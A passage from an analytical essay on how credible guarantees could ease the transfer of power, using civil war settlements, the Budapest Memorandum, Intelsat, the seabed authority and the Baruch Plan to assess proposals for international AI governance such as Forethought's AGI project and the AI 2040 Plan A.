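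Outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where peace already looks likely, which would make the guarantees seem more effective than they are. Walter also counts a settlement as a success if it lasted five years. The successes include Lebanon's 1976 settlement, although historians usually date that country's civil war from 1975 to 1990.

According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show its resolve, such as troops already in place. *External intervention in civil wars* (2022), a doctoral thesis at King's College London, similarly found that promising protection worked less well than deploying forces with a mandate to intervene.

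The guarantor also has to stay. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces withdrew after the settlements of 1973 and the fighting resumed. Walter concludes that their presence had done no good because they never intended to remain past a set date, which was often publicly declared. If a guarantee has a sunset clause, an incumbent can accept that its seat or veto will expire, but it needs the enforcer to remain until then, and preferably until the new institutions can protect it without help.

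Parties that kept more power needed less protection from outside. Sudan's 1972 agreement gave the south its own regional government and tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The rebels' outside protection was little more than the Ethiopian emperor's personal assurance of their safety. Lebanon's 1958 settlement did little more than create a four-member coalition cabinet, and some 14,000 American troops backed it.

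Zimbabwe's settlement of 1979 fell between the two. White Rhodesians kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force, and the rebels got the protection of 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Two years earlier, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe had said he would rather have the rebels control the army and Ian Smith, the white prime minister, hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. An AI incumbent might likewise see little value in a seat on a council that had no control over computers, staff or inspections.

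A national government or court can enforce a promise made to a company. But no third country could punish the United States or China for cheating, as Britain could have punished either side in Zimbabwe. A guarantee to a leading state would therefore have to depend mainly on what that state kept.

#### Early payment and later need

A recipient that gets its benefits early relies less on promises. In the worked example, the rising party can pay at most 1 in the first year, because that is all the prize yields. If an outside donor added another 1 at signing, the declining party would need a q of only about 0.33, instead of 0.61. But a recipient that already has the money has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. The donor could reduce that risk by paying an instalment each time the recipient completed a step.

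A party is also more likely to keep a promise if it will need the recipient later. The ANC needed the old civil service, and an international AI authority would need the companies' engineers, who could leave if it broke a promise to them. The engineers would lose this protection once AI could do their work.

Fearon also points out that repeated dealings cannot keep two parties honest if a single betrayal could permanently eliminate one of them. He compares such parties to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither could count on being able to retaliate. If a decisive lead in AI were as final as Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines implies, the prospect of future cooperation would not reassure the side that fell behind.

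### Why governments struggle to bind their successors

A government can find it hard to make a believable promise even to its own citizens. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another as a source of commitment problems, alongside the lack of any authority above states. If a law guaranteed an AI company ten years of protected work, a later majority could repeal it. The lawmakers who passed it might be sincere, but their successors would already have the company's concession and would see mainly the burden of keeping the promise.

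Several arrangements make it harder, though not impossible, for a new government to go back on a promise. In research that Powell cites, politicians who expect to lose office may insulate a policy from political control, even though this makes it less efficient, because their opponents will then find it harder to undo. A party may also run up debt so that the next government has less to spend on programmes the party dislikes. South Africa's drafters relied on a constitutional court. A contract offers weaker protection because a later government can still break it, though a court may order that government to pay damages.

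Leaders also bargain with their own jobs in mind. Powell models a country that would gain from a settlement but whose leaders would be more likely to lose office if they accepted it. Those leaders may prefer a conflict that leaves the country poorer but keeps them in charge. A guarantee that protects a state's interests could therefore fail because it does nothing for the people who have to sign it. The same could be true of a company whose board would gain from a deal that put its chief executive out of a job.

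### The Budapest Memorandum

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Soviet nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to remove them all and to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a state without nuclear arms. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it written assurances. Ukraine's case is a good test of the theory because the country was permanently giving up a source of power in return for promises.

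In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three powers undertook:

- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- to refrain from threatening or using force against its territory or political independence, and never to use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter;
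- to refrain from economic coercion designed to make Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights serve their own interests;
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against any NPT member without them, unless that state attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state;
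- to consult with one another and with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

In the first five points of the Budapest Memorandum, the three powers "reaffirm" commitments, so these points mostly restate what those powers had already accepted elsewhere. Neither the United States nor Britain promised to defend Ukraine. The text sets no penalty for a breach and names nobody to judge one. Summaries can make it sound stronger than it is. For example, the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* describes a commitment to call on the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, but omits the condition that nuclear weapons be involved.

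Ukraine demanded security guarantees but did not get them, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Diplomats quoted in WISE International's *NPT and East Europe*, a digest of press reports from 1994, said that the West could not offer Ukraine what it had refused Poland and Hungary. One worried that an offer would look like giving in to nuclear blackmail.

By the standards above, this was a weak guarantee. Ukraine kept none of the weapons. Russia, the neighbour it had most reason to fear, was one of the three guarantors and could veto any action by the Security Council. The other two had not committed to using force. American aid for dismantling the weapons was more dependable, because Ukraine did not have to wait decades to find out whether it would arrive. Euromaidan Press credits Ukraine's ratification of the NPT to Washington's active involvement and greater flexibility in releasing that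 aid.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. That October, Ukraine registered the Budapest Memorandum with the United Nations, almost twenty years after signing it. This put the promise formally on record but gave nobody a new duty to enforce it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The theory explains the broken promise more easily than it explains Ukraine's signature. The inequality implies that Ukraine should have rejected so unreliable a guarantee unless it had little to gain by holding out, which was probably the case. Moscow still controlled the codes needed to launch the missiles, and keeping the missiles would have put Western aid and good relations at risk. A country with so little to gain by refusing may accept a weak promise because it is better than none, so Ukraine's signature is weak evidence that it believed the promise.

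The United States and China have much more to gain by holding out than Ukraine had, and neither would need to settle for assurances and a duty to consult, as Ukraine did in the Budapest arrangement. An American promise not to exploit China's restraint would also repeat the worst feature of that arrangement, because China would be relying on the state it most feared.

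## Has a leading state ever accepted a dominant vote that would expire?

Unlike South Africa's National Party and Ukraine, which both bargained from weak positions, the United States was in a strong position in 1964, when it agreed to share control of communications satellites through a new organisation, Intelsat. It was the only country that had built and launched such satellites. It took a majority of the votes and an American company ran the system, but the United States also promised in the treaty to negotiate a permanent settlement within about five years. It lost its majority in 1973, and the company's management role ended in 1979.

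### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. Congress had created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), for the purpose in 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered its first satellite before any other country signed up. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), a briefing for talks in Rome, estimated that Europe was at least several years from launching a communications satellite on its own rockets, and many years from a competitive system.

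The main reasons for sharing were political. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in response, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In his *Letter to the Vice President* (1961) he asked for a system that would serve the world, with particular attention to "newly developing nations". Washington hoped to spread American influence in those countries and keep them from turning communist, and a network that one superpower owned and imposed would have been poor propaganda.

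The US government also wanted to forestall a satellite system planned by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T's satellites would use medium orbits and need expensive ground stations, and the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can work with simpler, more portable stations.

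There was also a practical reason. The United States didn't need foreign technology, but it couldn't run a global satellite network without other governments' consent. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so those governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. They also had a say over radio frequencies, which were allotted by an international body in which each country had one vote.

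This makes Intelsat a favourable case for transition guarantees. The United States had decided to share before it worked out what position to keep, so the guarantee only had to make sharing tolerable.

### The terms of 1964

The State Department paper anticipated the bargain. It suggested that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". It predicted that the Europeans would press for assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as a condition for letting COMSAT manage the system at first.

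COMSAT wanted to negotiate with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a group. Britain and France led the group, according to Chayes's March 1964 *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. Forethought says both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore had good reason to delay the permanent settlement until they were stronger, while the Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

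The interim agreement listed nineteen countries as founders when it opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Each had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic. The forecasts included long-distance calls within American territory, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure.

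The United States began with a 61.0 per cent share, according to the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). With that figure, the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1 per cent, which is inconsistent with its statement that the share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the total, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion, so a share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9 (60.1 × 0.83). A share of 61.0 per cent could fall only to 50.6 (61.0 × 0.83), so new members could not end the American majority.

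| Share of votes (%) | At the start | If new members took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to seek unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority of votes was enough to decide ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members holding at least 8.5 of the other votes attended.

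Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and new members' quotas. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 in all. The other eighteen founders had only 39 votes between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5 votes to the American 61, so the United States also needed some support from Europe.

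The Europeans could delay some of these decisions but not block them. If the committee had not settled the type of satellite for global coverage within 60 days of a proposal, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The same applied to budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases of the programme. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could then proceed with their support alone. On other major matters, such as charges, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

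These thresholds stayed fixed as countries joined, so the countries able to block a given decision changed. Once new members had taken their full 17 per cent, Canada, Australia and Japan would have only 7.1 votes, and Washington would need at least one more partner to reach 8.5. But Washington could also seek all 12.5 votes from the new members instead of from Europe. Forethought reports that, in practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

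COMSAT's position as manager gave the United States influence between votes. The company drew up budgets, recommended satellite designs and chose most contractors, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. If bids were equally good, the work was to go to members' countries roughly in proportion to their quotas, so European industry could expect some orders, but only where it could compete.

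### A duty to negotiate, with no fixed end

The committee had to report on a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim to bring a new agreement into force by 1 January 1970. That agreement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and let all its parties help set general policy. It also had to protect members' existing investments, which mattered most to the largest investor.

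The interim agreement had no true sunset clause, because it would last until a definitive agreement replaced it, however long that took. The committee could also recommend keeping the interim arrangements permanently. In a draft for the US delegation, COMSAT (1969) pointed out that the agreement did not define when its replacement would count as in force.

The negotiators eventually answered that question in the definitive treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). To take effect, it had to be accepted by two-thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept its majority by refusing to ratify.

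The other members therefore had a promise of talks but no assurance that the talks would succeed. They had some leverage, because any of them could leave on three months' notice, and a few large departures would have damaged the single global system that Washington wanted. But until they had their own rockets and satellites, leaving would have hurt them too.

### Why Washington let the majority go

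The conference opened in February 1969. Leonard Marks, the first head of the US delegation, thought one meeting would be enough. The talks took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the delegation from the end of 1969 (Seavey, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79 during the talks, and most of them wanted an international organisation rather than one run by an American company.

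Japan and Australia put together a compromise package in 1970, and the conference agreed on a final text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, ending the US majority three years after the target in the interim agreement.

Washburn told Seavey that COMSAT gave up its veto because its managers could see that its ownership share would fall anyway. Ownership depended on use of the system, countries were joining quickly, and American use would keep growing but more slowly than everyone else's. By insisting on its majority, the United States would have protected a shrinking advantage and antagonised the countries whose ground stations and business it needed.

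Washburn was describing his own achievement fourteen years later, so he had reason to make the retreat sound wise. But the 1964 briefing had predicted that American bargaining power would decline, which supports his account.

The US voting majority had also served most of its purpose already. Forethought argues that Washington cared most about influence over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange. Washington got the geostationary system it wanted. The first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in 1965, and Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

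COMSAT found the change harder to accept. Washburn remembered that its chairman, General James McCormack, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. John Johnson, COMSAT's chief representative at the talks, fought hard for the company but moved on when he lost a point. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that until the last moment it was unclear whether COMSAT would sign, though Washburn did not recall any such doubt.

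The company was less free to refuse than the government, because it owed its position to an act of Congress. Its representatives sat on the US delegation, where officials settled most disagreements. They took the hardest to the State Department, and at least one to the White House.

### What the United States still held

Under the 1971 agreement, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the new board of governors, however much of the system it owned. Any votes above that limit went in equal shares to the other governors. The United States could therefore pay for half of the system and have only 40 per cent of the votes.

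A substantive decision could pass in two ways. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, but the United States could prevent that with its 40 per cent of the votes. All but three of the governors could also approve it, however many votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. It could block amendments to the treaty on similar terms, unless at least 85 per cent of member countries accepted them.

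COMSAT's exit was more gradual. It kept the technical management under a contract that ended in early 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. Intelsat paid COMSAT's costs plus a fixed fee. A secretary general took over some administration at once, and a director general was due to take charge of all management by the end of 1976. COMSAT would then work under the director general for the last two years or so of its contract. After the contract ended, the director general still had to contract out technical work as far as practicable. COMSAT could compete for that work, but the treaty reserved none of it for the company.

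This part of the guarantee had a fixed end date and ended on time. The board had to start studying permanent management within a year and report within four, and the members had to adopt a new structure within five. Under this schedule, a replacement for COMSAT should be ready when its contract ran out.

The United States also kept advantages that did not depend on votes. Intelsat's headquarters were in Washington, and the treaty did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security. Most important, the United States still had the rockets to launch satellites. In the negotiations it had reluctantly agreed that members could set up regional satellite systems, but they first had to ask Intelsat's assembly, where each country had one vote, whether a new system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. The assembly's answer was only a recommendation, which a member could legally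 ignore.

A European government that did so would still need a launch. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson described US launch policy to COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, in his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. The United States would promise in advance to launch a regional system only if two-thirds of the assembly approved it. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if Washington objected that the system would harm Intelsat. In a covering note, he told Charyk that he had used wording Charyk had passed to his office. COMSAT, which was losing its veto, had thus helped shape a policy that partly made up for the loss.

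Such leverage can weaken over time. American conditions on launching Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. But in 1971, its own rockets made it much easier for Washington to accept fewer votes.

### The seabed seat that the United States never took up

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created the International Seabed Authority to license mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. President Reagan refused to sign it. He objected to limits on production, to rules that could make mining companies sell their technology, and to the lack of an assured American role in decisions.

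In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries. They dropped the production limits and compulsory sales, and reserved a permanent seat on the Authority's 36-member council for the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force, which was the United States. The seat would be one of four for large consumers or importers of the minerals, and any three of those four members could block a major decision. The five largest contributors to the budget were also guaranteed seats on the finance committee, but that guarantee would expire once the Authority could fund itself.

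The rules protected early investors too. A 1982 resolution had given exclusive rights to explore particular areas to "pioneer investors", mostly state-backed enterprises or consortia that had each spent at least $30 million on seabed mining. The 1994 agreement let them convert these rights into 15-year exploration contracts and promised comparable terms to American consortia if their government joined. This was grandfathering, which means allocating rights under new rules according to what each party already held.

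President Clinton's administration signed the agreement, and the United States took part provisionally until 1998. But the Senate has never voted on ratification, which needs a two-thirds majority. In 2012, 34 senators, enough to defeat it, said they would vote against it. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body, and many thought the United States already had the navigation rights it needed under customary law. The country also had its own 1980 law for licensing seabed mining, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it.

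The offer of a permanent seat did not win over the United States on the seabed, although a temporary majority had done so in Intelsat. This is probably because the United States could do more alone on the seabed. A satellite call to Brazil required a station in Brazil, but an American company could lift minerals from the Pacific without another government's help, though it risked a legal dispute. In the bargaining model, the United States therefore had more to gain by holding out over the seabed. The negotiators had also written the offer to suit the executive and the mining companies, but a minority of senators could block it.

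### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the American plan for controlling them. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

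The plan protected the United States, as the leading state, during the transition by letting it keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. The stages would follow in order, but the plan set no date for the last one.

Moscow faced a severe commitment problem because it would have had to make its concessions first. It would have had to admit inspectors, give up control of its uranium and abandon its own bomb project while its rival was still armed. If Washington then found fault with the controls and kept its weapons, the Soviet Union could have done little to make it disarm. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

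The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The United States would then have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

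The plan might have failed even with a firm end date. Stalin already had a large bomb programme, and historians disagree about whether either government was ready to accept terms acceptable to the other. But without a date, the Soviet government could not tell how long it would be expected to remain in an inferior position.

### When rivals accept a leader's advantage

The United States, as the leading state in Intelsat, accepted a dominant vote, agreed to renegotiate it and then gave it up. The other governments that accepted this temporary dominance were mostly allies, customers or neutral countries. They could not build a better system soon, and they expected their position to improve. An American majority on a satellite committee also did not threaten their survival.

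The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. American officials raised the subject with Moscow several times in 1963 and received no positive answer. The State Department told its delegates that Soviet participation was desirable but not worth a delay. In 1971 Moscow set up a rival network, Intersputnik, which remained small. Intelsat could succeed without the Soviet Union because a rival network did it little harm, whereas nuclear disarmament required Soviet participation.

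Intelsat is a fairly close precedent for an American-led AI project that offered its allies a growing share of the votes. A worldwide AI pause would need China's agreement. The Baruch Plan is the closer parallel for that, because Beijing would have to give something up while the United States still led. None of the three cases shows a leader's main rival accepting such terms. An offer to Beijing would at least have to improve on Baruch's by setting a date for the American advantage to end and tying each Chinese concession to an American one that Beijing could check.

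## What role would incumbents keep in an international AI project?

Forethought has adapted the Intelsat settlement into a plan for AI, with a draft treaty in plain English. The United States would own 52 per cent of a joint project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, but would need some of its allies' votes for the biggest decisions. Existing AI companies would do the work under contract. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the plan as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but it is detailed enough to work out who could outvote whom.

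### Forethought's plan

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. The draft divides the equity as follows:

- 52 per cent to the United States;
- 15 per cent to the other eight founders together;
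- 10 per cent to all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not attacked a member and had not trained an AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. The limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in four months at full speed. Countries in good standing would get access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut countries not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

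In Forethought's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty text is looser and would let a member train a model above the limit if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A company might, for example, get permission to build a large model for medicine.

The United States would gain money, staff and chips from an international project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and even the United States might want to share that cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project that their governments helped run, and the chip-making members could give the project priority for new chips.

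Those members could also threaten to withhold chips, or the machines that make them. Forethought suggests that the smaller countries form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over satellites. It thinks their threats might not need to be very credible, because they would be asking for so little. Their leverage is uneven, though, since the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, while New Zealand has nothing similar to withhold. Forethought would not make Taiwan a founder, even though it has the most important chip factories, because it thinks leaving Taiwan out would make China more likely to join.

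### Who could outvote whom

Votes would be proportional to equity. If all 100 points of equity carried votes, the United States would have 52, enough to decide any ordinary matter alone and to block any proposal from the rest of the world.

Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7 points, so Washington would need another 14.7. The other founders have 15 between them, which is just enough if they all agree. If a founder with more than a third of a point refused, Washington would need votes from other shareholders.

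The major decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, and whether to amend the treaty. The size and timing of training runs are not among them, so the allies would influence those mainly through a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes. Within that policy, Washington could set the speed of development, which a slowdown has to control.

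Enforcement is also a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself, much as Russia could block Security Council action over Ukraine. Forethought would rely instead on physical safeguards, such as kill switches in the data centres and encrypted model weights. Shamir's secret sharing could protect the weights by splitting the key into pieces. Any six of the nine founders could combine their pieces to decrypt the weights, but five could learn nothing about the key from theirs. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, however, so this would protect stored copies better than working ones.

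In Forethought's summary, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the United States would need the support of five others. The draft treaty at the end of the same document omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The omission matters because companies and individuals can own shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. It could then make every major decision alone, and only the founders' rule would still limit its votes. The American share would reach two-thirds as soon as non-voting shareholders owned 22 points, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

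The treaty text neither requires this recount nor rules it out. Vote share "in proportion to equity" could be based on the equity that voters hold or on all equity. If it is based on all equity, the companies' shares go unused, and Washington still needs 14.7 points from a smaller pool of voters.

The reserved 10 per cent is unclear too. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries in good standing need not be members, so their shares may carry no votes. The possible readings give very different results:

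| If companies own all 23 points on sale | US share of votes | Extra points Washington needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Only voters' equity counts; reserved shares vote | 67.5% | None |
| Only voters' equity counts; reserved shares do not vote | 77.6% | None |
| All equity counts; reserved shares vote | 52% | 14.7 of the other 25 |
| All equity counts; reserved shares do not vote | 52% | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 |

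The same few lines could therefore give Washington complete control or almost every founder a veto. Washington might have control from the first day, because the 23 points go on sale in stages and carry no votes until someone buys them. If the United States received its full 52 points at the start, it could have two-thirds of the active votes before any company had invested.

This is probably an oversight, because Forethought intends the major decisions to put "meaningful constraints on US power". Moving the founders' rule into the treaty would fix it. The drafters could also copy Intelsat's 1964 wording, which required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own votes by a fixed margin, so that Washington would need partners however large its share became.

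The treaty is interim, and its parties would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. If it arrived in 2043, governments would have only two years to make those arrangements.

The draft has no fallback if the deadline passes without a new agreement, so the American majority would presumably continue, as it did in Intelsat. Intelsat's quotas at least shrank as countries joined, whereas the American share in the draft is fixed at 52 per cent.

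Forethought defends the American majority as necessary for getting any international control. *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of its proposal, concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population but assumes that the United States would not accept less. It also reports growing doubts about whether such a project is desirable, because AI that improves itself may advance less explosively than Forethought once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. If so, the case for giving one project a monopoly would be weaker.

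### What the companies would keep

Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors but does not promise any of them the work. Intelsat's founders gave COMSAT a firmer guarantee in 1964 by naming it manager in their agreement. Under Forethought's draft, a company would need two-thirds of the votes to win the contract, so even an American favourite would probably need support from abroad. The project would own the models, and the company could sell them as its own only with the approval of two-thirds of the votes.

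In return, the contractor could work on training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than it could otherwise expect. Its rivals in member countries would also lose the right to race against it. That would satisfy much of the winning company's demand for reciprocity. A company that lost would have to give up frontier work or ask the project's permission to continue. If three companies think they are equally likely to win a single contract, each would expect a two-in-three chance of losing, and all three may oppose the plan. The draft allows several companies to share the work, which would reduce that risk.

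The larger training runs would also bring AGI closer. Forethought accepts this because it wants the project to have enough of a lead to stop and start safely at the most dangerous points. This approach would appeal to a company that wants to keep building, but it might not appeal to a government that wants an immediate slowdown.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave AI companies no frontier work to share. The United States and China would lead a halt to work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely, possibly for decades. MIRI admits that the halt would end the American lead, expose some sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

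An incumbent would get assurance that its rivals had stopped too. This comes close to the verifiable global freeze that Amodei has said he would support. But neither the company nor its investors would know when it could resume development. A sunset clause with a fixed date would reassure them, though it might also let development restart before anyone knew how to do it safely.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime that would limit training, restrict research and gather chips into fewer places, but it suggests an easier first step. The American and Chinese governments could tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Neither would have to slow down, and each would learn something about whether it could check the other's later promises.

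### Keeping the companies but opening their research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, keeps private companies and has no joint project. It is a year-by-year scenario of what might happen if governments followed the group's recommendations, called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

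Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of them. Finally, they would move these chips into licensed data centres that auditors from both sides could inspect.

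Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models in those data centres. Their models could not exceed a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time. Other countries would have little say in the rules but would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

In exchange, the companies would publish nearly all their research. The AI Futures Project expects this to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Companies would still keep their model weights secret because, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues, leaked weights would help secret projects and make misuse easier. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their staff, customers and right to train new models, but could no longer stay ahead by keeping discoveries to themselves.

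Plan A is a safer offer than Forethought's plan for a company that would otherwise lose the contract, but a worse one for a company confident of winning it. Neither plan guarantees that a particular company will keep its lead, but Plan A lets every company stay in business without winning a vote, which makes it more like the promise to South Africa's civil servants.

A government can treat a technology as dangerous without owning every company that works on it. American companies make nuclear weapons parts and run nuclear power stations under close government supervision. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that governments would leave AI companies in private hands, because leaders who thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would take the companies over, and leaders who didn't would have no reason to make the deal. The nuclear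 examples suggest this argument is too neat. Companies would still want protection against a takeover, though, and one president's promise of continued private ownership might not bind the next.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. By Friedman's account, Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. Plan A may still be better than every alternative, but a company offered the right to operate until 2040 should not count on having it for that long.

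### A partnership without the leaders

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier AI together. It argues that a partnership would protect their sovereignty, economies and security. The plan aims to reduce these countries' dependence on today's incumbents, so it is not an offer to the incumbents.

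According to the *Blueprint*, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. All countries other than the United States and China therefore have at most 10 per cent between them, and much of that is already used for other work. If five American companies divided the American capacity equally, each would have 15 per cent of the world total, so a partnership that somehow pooled all the capacity outside the two leading countries could still approach the capacity of one such company.

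Even an unfinished project could help the middle powers bargain. Forethought lists a rival programme, which it calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker, among the threats that could bring Washington into a joint project. In the bargaining model, a credible rival lowers what the United States can expect from holding out. But an effective rival also adds another developer to the race. A partnership formed to win a slowdown would have to promise to stop or merge its own programme once Washington agreed, and Washington would have to judge whether that promise was credible.

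### Who would settle disputes under Plan A?

Plan A gives far more detail about how to catch a violation than about how governments would decide what counts as one. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. American regulators want to ban it because they test a model before release and could not test what it learned afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also covers American companies. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

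The LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, accepted procedures meant to produce different outcomes than a test of strength would. Under Plan A, each side could destroy much of the other's computing power, and the critic thinks neither government would accept that risk without first knowing how the two would settle a disagreement.

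The critic also doubts that adding a procedure would be easy. With only two parties, any vote can end in a tie. If other countries break the tie, the side that expects to lose will object, and China would have particular reason to fear a majority of democracies.

A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought a loose arrangement was best. Governments would have to improvise case by case, the co-author said, but this would still be better than the present race, and the team would adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. The critic responded that the looseness could stop governments from signing.

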